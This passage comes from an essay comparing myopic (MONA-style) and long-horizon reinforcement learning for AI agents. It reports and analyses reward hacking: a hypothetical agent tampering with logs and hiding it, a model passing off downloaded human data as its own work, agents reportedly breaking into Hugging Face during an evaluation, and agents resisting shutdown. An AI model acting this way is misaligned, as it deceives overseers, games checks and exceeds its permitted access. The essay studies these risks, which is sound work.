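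One critic described how companies could unintentionally train on longer outcomes. Running an engineer's code is often a better test than reading it, so in the critic's example a company rewards its agent for code that works when it runs. The agent learns to tamper with the logs. The company finds out a month later and trains the agent on that discovery too, which discourages tampering but also favours any agent whose tampering stays hidden for more than a month. Defenders of the essay replied that the company would suffer much of the harm from such an agent, as it would with a dishonest employee, and would have good reason to stop.

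The argument from unpredictability also conflates predicting a single outcome with learning what works best on average. A manager may be unable to predict how any single supplier will respond, yet thousands of past negotiations could show that one opening works slightly better on average. Ordinary RL can learn such averages when the task is easy to repeat. Barak and Edelman's argument is much stronger for decisions that a company makes once a decade, where neither an overseer nor an algorithm has many results to learn from. Their 2022 assessment that RL had had very limited success outside games and other simple settings is now out of date.

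Far-sighted approval doesn't fully fit either of their categories. In an exchange on the forum LessWrong that appears in *All of benedelman's Comments + Replies*, Edelman discussed an agent whose reward depends on predicted long-term consequences instead of actual ones. He called it a possible middle ground, but said it felt closer to a long-term agent. He asked why the agent wouldn't include disempowering people in its earlier plans if the predictions were accurate enough to show that doing so would be useful. Ngo's berry example raises the same problem.

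### Long runs and several short ones

Recent agents benefit from working for longer on some tasks. In *Infrathon*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to speed up or otherwise improve the software that trains and runs other AI models. On six of the tasks, they tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 by comparing one long run with the best of several independent short runs that used the same total computing time, such as one 24-hour run against four six-hour runs.

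On tasks that involved a whole training or operating system, the best of four short runs achieved 77.3 per cent of the long run's performance, compared with 96.9 per cent for single components and 102.6 per cent for individual computations. The long run did better in nine of the 12 comparisons (two models on six tasks each), including all six with GPT-6 Astra. Short runs did better in the other three, all with Claude Opus 5.5.

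This comparison varied how long the agents worked but used the same trained models in the long and short runs, so the results don't show whether training on distant outcomes gave the models the ability to use the extra time. The short runs also started from scratch, whereas a myopic agent can build on its earlier steps for as long as the task lasts. The results do suggest that agents do worse on some long tasks when they have to keep starting again.

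In one of the long runs, Claude Opus 5.5 also developed a method that compressed the working memory of video-generating models by an average factor of 19.86, compared with 6.82 for a human-designed method. It submitted a series of versions and used the measured results to improve them. The final method combined principal component analysis with entropy coding. Both are standard techniques, so a knowledgeable overseer might well have approved of trying it, even though people hadn't achieved the result themselves.

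In an early attempt at the same task, the model downloaded the human designers' data and submitted it as its own work. Another AI model, which checked submissions against the instructions before anyone scored them, rejected the submission. An overseer who judges an action before seeing its result can also stop this kind of cheating, because the cheating happens within a single submission.

### When the lost performance is worth accepting

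In 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on then-current systems because they thought agents were still weak and did mostly low-stakes work. An undetected reward hack could therefore do only limited harm, while losing useful new strategies was a real drawback. Developers could usually deal with reward hacking by noticing the bad behaviour and changing the reward.

That approach works only if people can recognise that something has gone wrong, correct it without spoiling the agent's other abilities, and switch off and replace the old agent before it does serious damage. Farquhar and colleagues expected developers to be able to replace near-term systems safely, but not necessarily later ones that handle complex work in real time or resist being switched off. It is unclear whether their assumption of limited risk still holds after the August 2026 report by METR, an organisation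 that evaluates AI systems, on OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation.

Which training method is better can depend on how much harm a reward hack would do. Suppose ordinary RL finds strategies that the purchasing manager would have rejected. Nine in ten save the company £20,000 each, and the rest are reward hacks that cost it £50,000 each. On average, each strategy is worth £18,000 − £5,000 = £13,000, so the company gains by using ordinary RL. If each hack costs £500,000 instead, the average becomes a loss of £32,000, and the company does better with the myopic agent. The manager would struggle to estimate how many of the strategies are hacks, because the hacks that matter most are the ones he fails to recognise.
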